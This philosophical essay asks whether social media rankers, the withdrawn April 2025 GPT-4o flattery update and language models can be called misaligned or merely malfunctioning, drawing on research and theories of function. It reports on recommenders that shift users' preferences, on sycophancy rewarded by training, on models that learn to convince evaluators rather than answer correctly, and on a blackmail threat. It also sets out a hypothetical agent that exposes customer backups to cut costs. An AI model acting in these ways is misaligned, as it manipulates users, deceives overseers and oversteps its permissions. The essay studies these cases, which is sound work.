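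Gauthier and colleagues come closest to testing how a real feed affects opinions. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but those who switched the other way did not move back. The researchers attribute this difference to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

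So a feed can change people's opinions, and the change can outlast the ranking that caused it. This supports part of Stuart Russell's claim. But the people in this experiment moved in one political direction without becoming more hostile to the other party, and nobody measured whether their clicks had become easier to predict.

The results for X in Stray and colleagues' experiment also make it hard to see the feed as a skilled maximizer. Outsiders increased the time users spent on X by adding posts chosen for other reasons, which they should not have been able to do if X's ranking had already got as much time out of its users as any ranking could. (The extension only worked on desktop computers, so time on phones may have changed differently.) However, people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, mainly with the one that added news and one that added posts challenging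 political stereotypes.

### Causing a shift and pursuing it

A simple calculation shows what it would take for a feed to pursue a change in its users. In this example, a ranker shows a user one post a day for ten days. She clicks a gardening post with probability 0.5 and an angry political post with probability 0.4. Each political post she sees increases her taste for them and raises the chance that she clicks the next one by 0.05.

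Gardening every day: 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected clicks

Politics every day: 0.40 + 0.45 + … + 0.85 = 6.25 expected clicks

A ranker that maximizes only the next click will show her gardening every day, and she will never develop the taste for politics. A system that maximizes clicks over the whole ten days will start with politics, even though it gets fewer clicks at first. If her tastes could not change, ten days of politics would bring in only 4 clicks, and the same system would show her gardening instead. It is therefore pursuing the shift in her tastes as a means to clicks. It meets the condition that Kenton and colleagues set for agents, since it would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

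If her chance of clicking a political post had started at 0.55, the ranker that maximizes the next click would show her politics every day, and her taste for it would grow just as much. But the ranker would have shown her the same posts even if her tastes were fixed, because 0.55 is more than 0.5, so it causes the shift without pursuing it. Someone who saw only the posts and their effect on her could not tell which kind of system had chosen them.

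Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the first kind in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argued that training a recommender for long-run engagement gives it an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They trained a model on records of past behavior to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalized changes outside a range judged safe. One option was to base that range on how preferences would have changed without interference. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. Because the users were simulated, the results show what a long-run objective can reward but are not evidence of what any company's feed has done.

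Training a system only for immediate rewards may not remove the incentive. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They gave learning programs a repeated choice in which giving up some reward now led to more at the next step. A program trained only for immediate reward should never make that sacrifice, but some did when an outer process compared a population of programs over longer periods and copied the successful ones. In a toy model of content recommendation, the same sort of outer process improved its results by changing the users. Regularly moving the programs between environments helped, because a program then no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

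Social media companies also test different versions of a ranker on different groups of users and keep the version that does best, often judged by whether people come back. Each version may rank posts only by the user's predicted next response, but one could still win the test by changing users so that they return more often. Nobody has shown that this happened on X, whose published code describes a next-response ranker. Google engineers reported in 2019 that they had chosen YouTube videos using reinforcement learning, which can also give a system credit for later clicks. Stuart Russell's argument applies most directly to systems trained this way. It applies to a next-response ranker only if a process outside the ranker selects it for its effects on people.

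### Optimization without an agent

An optimization process reliably pushes some quantity up or down, whether or not any agent in it has that as a goal. It is hard to define this without including everything that has a steady effect. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Daniel Filan, 2018) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps far more water in the bottle than would otherwise stay there, though it would be silly to call the cap an optimizer. Filan concluded that we have to look at how a thing works, as well as what it achieves, to tell whether it is an optimizer.

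In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined optimizing systems in a way that excludes the cap for another reason. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so after a disturbance. For example, a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. If someone pours out half the water, the cap does nothing to bring the water back. Flint did not require one part of the system to be an agent that acts on the rest. He counted a house under construction, together with its builders, as one optimizing system.

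By this definition, a ranker with fixed weights and a frozen model is more like the cap. The case is different if we include the people who write the posts, the regular retraining of the model and the company's tests. If moderators remove a popular kind of provocation, writers may try other kinds until one draws replies. The retrained model will then predict those replies and move the new posts up. If engagement recovers like this after many different disturbances, the whole arrangement is an optimizing system for engagement, even if no writer or engineer wants anyone to be provoked.

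Some evidence supports parts of this loop. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content. Milli and colleagues note that writers may learn to produce what the algorithm rewards, which an audit at one point in time would miss. But Flint's definition depends on how reliably engagement recovers after a disturbance, and we don't know this for a real platform.

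The philosopher's question of who wants the outcome matters even less in AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 account of "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue no matter which agents perform the steps. In one of his stories, companies hand their management to AI systems one after another because those that do so outcompete the rest. The companies end up trading mostly with each other and using up resources that humans need. Replacing the managers of any one company would not help, since its competitors would take over its business.

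Similarly, if an engineer refused to raise the weight of replies, a colleague might do it, and if the whole company refused, its users might move to a rival with a more absorbing feed. Whether competition is that strict is a factual question. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, but agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state. They suspect that feeds are easier to change than companies suggest.

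### Is harm evidence of misalignment?

Großmann, who wants the target fixed in advance, argues that harmful outcomes alone can't establish that a system is misaligned. He draws a comparison with the law of negligence, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. His argument applies to people who would skip the question of optimization and call a feed misaligned because it has made its users angrier. Judging by consequences also leaves open how long to wait, since a feed might look harmless after seven weeks and harmful after ten years.

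He also argues that a system may change the preferences we measure it against, a problem he calls "performative target shift" and one that is particularly serious for recommenders. X's algorithm, for example, changed which accounts people followed. Anyone who later judged the feed by posts from followed accounts would be using a standard that the algorithm had helped to set. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

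One can reply that a stated objective provides a fixed standard even if the system isn't an agent. Some months before Großmann's paper, LaCroix (2026) described misalignment in a way that allows for this, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He holds that AI systems have no values of their own, only the objectives that people program into them. Misalignment can then be a gap between the programmed objective and what the people concerned really want. A company could announce in advance that the political posts it ranks highest should be ones that users say they want to see, and name the survey it will use. If the posts then did worse in that survey than a chronological feed, the ranking would have missed its target, whether or not anyone was harmed.

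Großmann could accept this, since he grants that alignment with a specified target is testable in principle. He objects to choosing the target after seeing the damage. The reply doesn't fully resolve his worry about shifting preferences, however. To deal with that, the company would have to survey people before they used the feed, or compare users with people who had never used it. It would still have to decide whether people's old preferences should count for more than their new ones.

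Even when the standards are fixed, whether a feed is misaligned depends on which one is used, so "the feed is misaligned" can't be judged true or false until the speaker names a target. Twitter's 2023 ranking was aligned almost by definition with the weighted sum it used to rank tweets. Compared with a chronological feed, it was better at keeping people on the site and slightly better at showing them tweets they wanted, but worse at showing them political tweets they wanted.

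### The model, the weights, the loop and the company

The speaker also has to say which part of the arrangement is misaligned. The model is meant to predict responses, so if the user in the first example really has a 5 percent chance of replying to the jibe, the model has worked as intended. But its predictions could be biased in ways that the published weights would not reveal. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that releasing part of the code can settle accusations that X favors its owner, Elon Musk, partly because the role of Grok in the ranking is unclear.

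In the case of the jibe, the weights are a better candidate for being called misaligned. They ranked the jibe above the photo even though the model predicted correctly, and changing one weight would reverse the order. Calling the weights misaligned with what the user wants is like saying that a search engine's ranking is not aligned with what its users want. It ascribes no motive to the weights, and an engineer can tell from it what to change.

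If the company then found that its next round of tests had brought the old weights back, the fault would lie in the testing loop. An engineer who corrected the weights by hand would have to keep doing so for as long as the company chose between rankings by how often people returned. Describing the loop as an optimization process is most useful in this case, because it implies that the problem will come back after someone has fixed it. We would predict the same of an agent that resisted correction, but here the remedy is to change what the tests reward.

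Finally, the company is an agent by most accounts. It has goals and would adopt different weights if they made more money, so even a motivational definition applies to it. When its managers know that a weighting makes users miserable and keep it for the advertising revenue, their goals conflict, in the ordinary sense, with what users want. "Conflict of interest" is a clearer name for this problem than "misaligned AI", because it directs the complaint at people who can answer it. LaCroix also allows that a system may work openly and as designed, yet still serve one group at another's expense. One remedy is to let someone else set the objective. For instance, Stray and Renée DiResta's MySky lets users of the social network Bluesky inspect and change their own feeds.

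On a motivational definition, a ranker that only predicts the next response is therefore neither aligned nor misaligned. Other parts of the arrangement may still resist attempts to change it. A regulator who looked for a goal in the ranker would find a list of weights, and might not think to ask how the company had chosen them.

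## A chatbot update withdrawn for flattery: malfunction or misalignment?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used at the time. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them, and four days later the company started to withdraw it. A weighted mix of signals had shaped the model's behavior, as happens with the ranking of a social media feed. No part had broken and the model did what its training had rewarded, yet the result was not what the company wanted. Whether people call this a malfunction or a misalignment affects where they look for the fault and what they expect the model to do next.

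### How the update went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its model updates. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of data and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

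The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of its users. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

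Some invented numbers show how two changes can each pass a test and still do harm together. Suppose that the main signal rates an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and that each of two new signals rates the flattering answer 0.5 points above the honest one. If engineers add one new signal and give it 30 percent of the weight, the honest answer leads by

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06.

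Training still favors honesty. If they add both, at 30 percent each, the main signal keeps only 40 percent and the lead becomes

0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.18,

so training now favors flattery.

None of OpenAI's tests before the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The model did well on prepared sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

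According to OpenAI, the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Late on Sunday OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. Restoring the earlier version took about another day.

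### What the updated model was for

An artifact malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, or when it does it but causes unintended harm. To say whether GPT-4o malfunctioned, we need to know what the updated model was supposed to do. Philosophers have several theories of what gives a thing its function, and where we locate the fault depends on which theory we use.

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory based on a thing's ancestry, in which a heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped and so helped their owners have descendants. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this history, so pumping is still its function.

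Reinforcement learning is a selection process too. The updated model tended to flatter because flattering answers had earned more reward, so by Wright's standard flattery was one of its functions, and the model performed it well. The fault would then lie with the people who chose the rewards. But OpenAI also selected this version for release because it expected a more useful chatbot. Millikan allows a new kind of artifact to take its function from its maker's intentions, and by that standard the model itself fell short. Anyone who explains the model's function by selection therefore has to say which selection determines it.

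Robert Cummins left history out of his 1975 theory of function. For him, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system that we are trying to explain. OpenAI's remark about its main reward signal fits this theory because it describes what the signal contributed to training as a whole. The remark also gives engineers a specific place to look, the mix of signals in which that contribution had become too small. Cummins's theory is less useful for establishing that anything went *wrong*. Flattery may contribute to a chatbot's ability to keep its users, and the theory gives no reason to treat honest advice as the better thing to explain. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, note that Millikan criticized Cummins for failing to account for things that have a function but don't perform it. Paul Davies replied that theories based on history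 do no better.

In their 2010 book *Technical Functions*, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain an artifact's function through its use plan, a series of actions by which someone reaches a goal using the artifact. The function is a capacity that makes the plan work. The designers must have selected the artifact for that capacity and told users about the plan, and people must have good reason to believe the plan will work. One plan for ChatGPT is to describe a problem, read the advice and act on it. This plan works only if the advice depends on the problem more than on what the user hopes to hear.

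On this theory, OpenAI's grounds for expecting such advice matter as well as the model's failure to give it. The company had good test results, but none of the tests covered sycophancy, and some of its own experts had doubts. It also admitted that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year. These users were following a plan that the designers had hardly considered. Floridi and colleagues hold that an artifact isn't malfunctioning when it does badly at a use that the designer did not intend and that common usage does not sanction, such as a telephone used as a doorstop. By 2025, asking a chatbot for personal advice was common usage, so this exemption does not cover it.

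| Source of the function | What the updated model was for | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by training | Earning reward, partly through flattery | The choice of rewards |
| The maker's intentions | Being a more useful chatbot | The model |
| Contribution to a larger system | Depends on the ability we want to explain | The mix of reward signals, if we want to explain honest advice |
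| A use plan | Giving advice that people can act on | The model, and the company's grounds for releasing it |

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunctions into two kinds. One is *dysfunction*, in which an artifact performs its function less reliably or less effectively than we can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the engine, and an old, cracked windshield wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. We judge dysfunction by comparing an item with others of its type, so a cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctioning if all guns of that model miss as often.

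An artifact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has an avoidable harmful effect. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a camera that takes good pictures but becomes hot enough to burn the photographer. A whole type of artifact can also misfunction. One model of gas range cooked food properly but scorched the floor underneath because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

Not every harmful effect is a misfunction. Cars with combustion engines pollute, but Floridi and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction as long as no comparable car can avoid it. They add that attitudes might change as cleaner cars become widely available at similar prices. A type misfunctions only if using it typically produces a side effect, that effect gives people a reason not to use it, and a comparable type with the same function could exist without it.

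If we treat flattery as a side effect, the GPT-4o update meets all three conditions. It flattered users often enough for many to notice, the flattery gave people a reason to avoid it, and the version OpenAI restored did the same job with less flattery. But flattery is not always a side effect. When a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and gets the right number along with praise for a brilliant question, the praise is a side effect, like the squeal of a slipping fan belt. When she asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and the model calls the plan inspired, the model has failed at its job, because it gave her flattery instead of the advice she wanted.

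Floridi and colleagues regard the requirement that a camera not burn anyone as a constraint on how it performs its function of taking pictures. One could object that this requirement is part of the function, so a hot camera fails to perform its function. They answer that nobody could then finish stating the function, because the list of things a camera shouldn't do has no end. The Model Spec contains many such constraints, including one against sycophancy, so OpenAI could say exactly which of its requirements the update had violated, even though it could not have listed every requirement in advance.

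### Can software malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues argue that software, considered as a type, cannot dysfunction. Suppose a programmer writing a program to multiply two numbers types a plus sign by mistake. Every copy of the program then adds, and all do so equally reliably. Each copy does what the code specifies, so the error is in the programmer's design rather than in any copy. If one copy fails because of a damaged disk or an overheated processor, the hardware is at fault.

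Floridi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a patch for the online game *EVE Online*. One of its files had the same name as a file that Windows needed to start up, and thousands of computers would not restart. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare a faulty one with. A program can still misfunction in a loose sense if a comparable program does the same job without the side effect, but they attribute even these cases to design errors. On their view, the flattery was a design error by OpenAI, and "the software malfunctioned" would be at best a loose description.

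De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that engineers completely control what a machine does through the software they write. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second is that software is self-contained. In practice, it depends on many people and other programs to create and run it, so its performance can get worse even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short summary of the article, adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

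Both assumptions are even less plausible for a trained model. Someone typed the plus sign, and a colleague could find it by reading the code, but GPT-4o's flattery did not come from an instruction that someone typed. Engineers wrote the training program and chose the rewards, and training set the model's weights, the huge collection of numbers that determines its answers. The model was not self-contained either. OpenAI reduced the flattery on Sunday night by editing the system prompt, without retraining, and the company had seen cases where the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse.

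It is also unclear what counts as a trained model's design. If the design is the final set of weights, the model always conforms to it. If it is the recipe of data, rewards and training code, a trained model can dysfunction after all. Training involves chance, so two runs of one recipe can produce models that behave somewhat differently. One of them may be less reliable than we can justifiably expect from that recipe, much as a factory sometimes makes a bad screwdriver. Copies of the finished model, by contrast, are as alike as copies of any other program.

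The fault in the GPT-4o update probably lay in the training recipe rather than in one bad run of it. If the mix of rewards favored flattery, as OpenAI believed, running the same recipe again would probably have produced another flattering model. Floridi and colleagues are therefore close to right about this case, provided that the choice of rewards counts as part of the design. De Haas and Houkes explain why such an error is so much harder to find than a wrong plus sign. That difficulty excuses OpenAI for not foreseeing how the changes would combine, but not for releasing the model after some of its testers had noticed that something was off.

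### "Malfunction" in law and official reports

Lawmakers and government advisers already use the word "malfunction" very broadly for AI systems. Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is a serious incident if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Later amendments left this definition unchanged.

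The Act does not define "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that an AI system malfunctions if any of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behavior. This definition is close to Houkes and Vermaas's theory because it relies on what the provider intended and told others, and it does not depend on whether the system has goals.

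The GPT-4o update fits the first half of the definition, because OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the model's effects on users. It may not fit the second half, because a model that does well on the provider's own tests can match its stated performance while flattering everyone, if those tests don't measure flattery.

If the user with the eating disorder had been real and had ended up in hospital after following the affirmations, this could have counted as serious harm to health under the draft. An indirect cause is enough if the harm would not have happened without it. But that doesn't settle whether OpenAI would have had to report the case, because the draft covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A separate article applies to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

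*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a report that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses the word "malfunction" much more broadly. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapter "Risks from malfunctions" covers both reliability problems, such as invented legal citations, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction.

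The heading doesn't quite fit everything under it. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. A system that obeyed would be doing what that person intended, so it would be malfunctioning only relative to what its developer, or the rest of us, wanted.

They also define "misaligned" in more than one way. In their summary of the section on loss of control, misaligned systems are those with goals that conflict with people's intentions. In the main text, they are those with a propensity to *behave* in ways that conflict with those intentions. The main text also applies the word to an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, on the grounds that nobody had intended such outputs. GPT-4o's flattery was a misalignment by the second definition, but by the first only if the model had a goal that conflicted with what OpenAI or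 its users intended.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divides malfunctions into two kinds. In a misalignment, the system's goals, and therefore its actions, differ from what people intended. Anything else that stops a system from working as intended is a "pure malfunction". The report's example is older GPT models that reacted strangely to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string so rare that the models had hardly learned to use it. When a user asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute".

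Stix and colleagues use this division to argue that solving the alignment problem would not rule out loss of control, because pure malfunctions would still happen. But the GPT-4o update is hard to place in this division. If the model had no goals, its flattery has to count as a pure malfunction, like the reaction to the rare string. Yet the two had little in common, because a gap in training caused that reaction, while training had repeatedly rewarded the flattery.

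### What "misaligned" adds

If misalignment is defined by behavior, calling the update misaligned may add nothing to calling it a malfunction in the Commission's sense, since both terms mean that it did not behave as its makers intended. The software developer Simon Willison called the case "an AI personality bug" in a blog post (2025), using neither term. The choice of term hardly mattered to the staff who withdrew the update, since restoring the old version would have worked either way.

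A chatbot can be misaligned without malfunctioning when its maker and its users want different things. If a company deliberately trained a chatbot to flatter people so that they would keep paying for it, the chatbot would work as the company intended but would be misaligned with its users' interests. Alignment with users' interests also differs from alignment with their opinions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* defines sycophancy as a model learning to align its answers excessively with the user's point of view. The updated GPT-4o was therefore aligned too closely with its users' opinions and poorly with their interests.

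"Misaligned" can also mean that a system has become skilled at the wrong thing. A cracked wiper only gets worse at cleaning the windshield, whereas the new version of GPT-4o seemed to please the people who tried it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result, in which training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. They call this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal people set for a system poorly matched the one they intended.

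Many ordinary faults become rarer as models improve, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has generally been true of invented facts. But they also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviors that the feedback rewards by mistake. Someone who thinks of flattery as a lack of skill might train the model for longer on the same rewards, which would probably make it better at flattering. This could happen even if the model had no goals, because it depends only on what the rewards favor. An investigator who hears "malfunction" or "operational failure" (a label that people first gave to some attacks by AI agents in 2026) may look for a broken part and overlook the rewards.

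In its strongest sense, calling a system "misaligned" is a claim about how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. The fault with the rare string gives little reason to expect trouble in conversations that don't contain it. But if GPT-4o had the goal of pleasing its users, we should expect it to find ways to please them in unfamiliar situations too, even where praise doesn't work. The reports give some support to the idea that it had this goal, because they describe more than praise. GPT-4o also reportedly fueled users' anger, which may be just what an angry person wants.

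A simpler explanation is that the model had a general habit of agreeing with whatever the user seemed to feel. OpenAI could have distinguished this habit from a goal of pleasing the user by having a tester say that she enjoyed harsh criticism and then submit an excellent essay. A model with that goal would have attacked the essay, while one with a habit of praise would have praised it. The tester would also have to vary what pleased her in many other ways, to rule out that the model was merely following a hint about style. OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user", but reported no such test in its account.

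If the model turned out to have only the habit, it would not be misaligned under a motivational definition, but it would still give bad advice about restaurants. OpenAI would have had to change the rewards in either case, because they had produced the behavior.

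## A language model answering questions in a chat

GPT-4o probably acquired its tendency to agree with users late in its training, whether that tendency was a goal of pleasing them or only a habit. A chatbot's language model is first trained only to predict text. The case for calling a language model neither aligned nor misaligned is strongest at this stage. Philosophers disagree about whether that description still fits when the model answers questions in a chat.

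### A model that only predicts text

A language model takes a sequence of words, or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each one that might come next. The first stage of training uses an enormous amount of text to adjust the model's weights so that it predicts better. Developers call the result a base model. To produce text, a separate program picks the next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

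A base model doesn't necessarily answer questions. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London (*Talking About Large Language Models*, 2022) gives the example of a user asking a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Text in which an answer directly follows a question is less common than text laid out like a play, so the chatbot puts a hidden script before the user's question. In the script, a knowledgeable AI called BOT answers people's questions. The model supplies "Burundi" because that is a likely next line.

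People who study base models sometimes call them simulators, because they can produce agents without being agents. If a story opens with a jewel thief, the model will write a thief who plans a robbery, and if it opens with a detective, the model will write someone who tries to stop her. It will also continue a weather report, which contains no agents. Similarly, the laws of physics govern a climber's movements without having the climber's goal. Accurate prediction is probably not a goal of the model either. We would expect a system with that goal to steer towards predictable text when it could, but training never rewarded this, because the model's predictions didn't affect which text it saw next.

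If alignment is defined by motivation, the thief may therefore be misaligned with almost everyone, while the base model is neither aligned nor misaligned. Her plan would be just as useful to a real thief.

### What further training adds

Developers then train the base model on conversations to make it a better assistant. Three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, say in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that this training mostly refines one character. They call it the Assistant and say that users are mainly talking to it. They think it is risky to ascribe goals to the model but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in novels. An alignment verdict might then apply to the Assistant but not to the model.

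Marks and his co-authors are unsure whether the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does. On one view, the model is like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged and the model might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. None of the characters would need to want engagement, so the drive towards it would belong to the model, much as it can belong to the testing loop around a social media feed.

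One of their experiments suggests that further training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, the model favored the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50 percent.

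The user was reporting the toss, so the preference appeared in words that weren't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle what the preference should be attributed to. But the observations make the "neither" verdict less secure for a model after this training than before it.

### Fenoglio's argument

Enzo Fenoglio of University College London thinks no amount of further training could make a difference. In *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), he denies that language models have goals and calls alignment "constraint engineering". His main argument concerns the norms of conversation and draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom.

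Brandom holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment, and that other people keep track of it. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, the customer can ask her why she thinks so, and a court may hold her responsible if she is wrong. Fenoglio argues that when a chatbot produces the same sentence, only humans take on commitments and keep track of them. They decide whether the sentence is correct and answer for what happens if someone acts on it. The sentence has no standing in the conversation until a person takes it up. He therefore considers it a category mistake to look inside the machine for understanding or responsibility.

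He applies this to alignment by arguing that training on people's ratings makes a model produce the answers raters preferred, without giving it their reasons for preferring them. He accepts that trained models have real faults, such as finding ways to score well without doing what their developers meant. But he compares these faults to metal fatigue, which is a real problem in aircraft even though aircraft have no desires. In his view, alignment research is quality control over artifacts. He warns that researchers who look for intentions in the machine will neglect the institutions that keep people accountable for it.

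Fenoglio considers evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. Jack Lindsey, one of the three Anthropic researchers, inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and found that this sometimes affected what they reported about their own states. The ability was limited and very unreliable. Fenoglio argues that even a reliable version would not amount to making a commitment, because the experiments show that an internal state caused a report, and a commitment requires a position among people who can challenge and sanction you. He concludes that no behavioral test could detect this position and that a more capable model would be no closer to having it.

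### A model that plans for days

We can test this conclusion on a more capable system. Suppose a company tells a model to cut the company's computing bill by a third before Monday. The model works through the weekend and drops one plan after finding that a contract forbids it. On Sunday it moves the customers' backups to cheap storage that anyone can read.

Fenoglio would call this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people set the objective and gave the model its permissions. He grants that a system can pursue its objective in ways nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can monitor, but on his account it has still only optimized the goal it was given and has not adopted one of its own.

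This is a good answer to the question of who should apologize to the customers. The company can't just blame the model. But anyone who gives this answer also accepts that the model pursues a goal, which is all that a motivational definition of alignment requires. It doesn't matter who supplied the goal, or whether the model can give reasons for it. A cat stalking a bird pursues a goal without having made any commitments.

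Fenoglio's argument therefore supports a different "neither" verdict, that language models are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy in Katherine Hawley's sense if they have no commitments. Showing that they have no goals would take a separate argument, which would have to consider what they can do. A model that loses track of its task after three steps could not have replaced its first plan, while one that works for days might replace its plan many times.

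The comparison with metal fatigue also fails here. The model might respond to locked backups by finding another way to cut the bill, whereas a crack in a wing doesn't grow differently because an engineer has started looking for cracks. Someone who treated the problem as a product defect might fix the storage settings and stop there.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the kind of standing he describes. Suppose they could, and one country lets AI systems own property and pay fines while its neighbor doesn't. A copy of a model in the first country might then be able to make commitments, while an identical copy in the second could not. Given the same instructions and access, both copies could still do the same thing with the backups. If being aligned or misaligned required this standing, only one copy could be called either, and a company deciding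 whether to run either copy would learn little from that verdict.

### Libraries and librarians

Interpretationists reject Fenoglio's picture. Like Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them predicts its actions well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), doesn't require the system to have a position in a community.

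The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a rival explanation of language models, comparing them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops her idea into a view called bibliotechnism. A library has no goals, so if the view is right, it gives another reason to call language models neither aligned nor misaligned.

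Lederman and Mahowald show that new sentences don't refute bibliotechnism, even though a photocopier can't produce a sentence that nobody wrote. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps the name for another at random. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name gets its meaning from people who have written about Obama, and the sentence gets its structure from the original. A language model could be doing something similar in a much more complicated way.

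New names for new things are harder for bibliotechnists to explain. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to invent a board game. The chatbot names one piece a "brindlewick" and later explains how the brindlewick moves. Nobody had used the word for that piece before, so the chatbot can't have borrowed this use from human writing. The simplest explanation is that it intended the word to stand for the piece. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnists can explain such cases only by making their view more complicated and less predictive. They conclude that, for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, these cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

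However, an intention to keep using a word for the same piece is very modest. It would make the chatbot more like a librarian than a library, so we could call the chatbot aligned or misaligned. But it would give us little to compare with human values, and a user who asked whether the chatbot was aligned would want to know about its other goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines both the internals of language models and their dispositions to act. It argues that the models meet key conditions for having internal representations under several philosophical theories. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when the researchers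 altered that representation. But the training rewarded legal moves rather than winning ones, so the model could track the game without trying to win. Evidence that a model represents the world is therefore not evidence that it has desires.

### How much of a mind?

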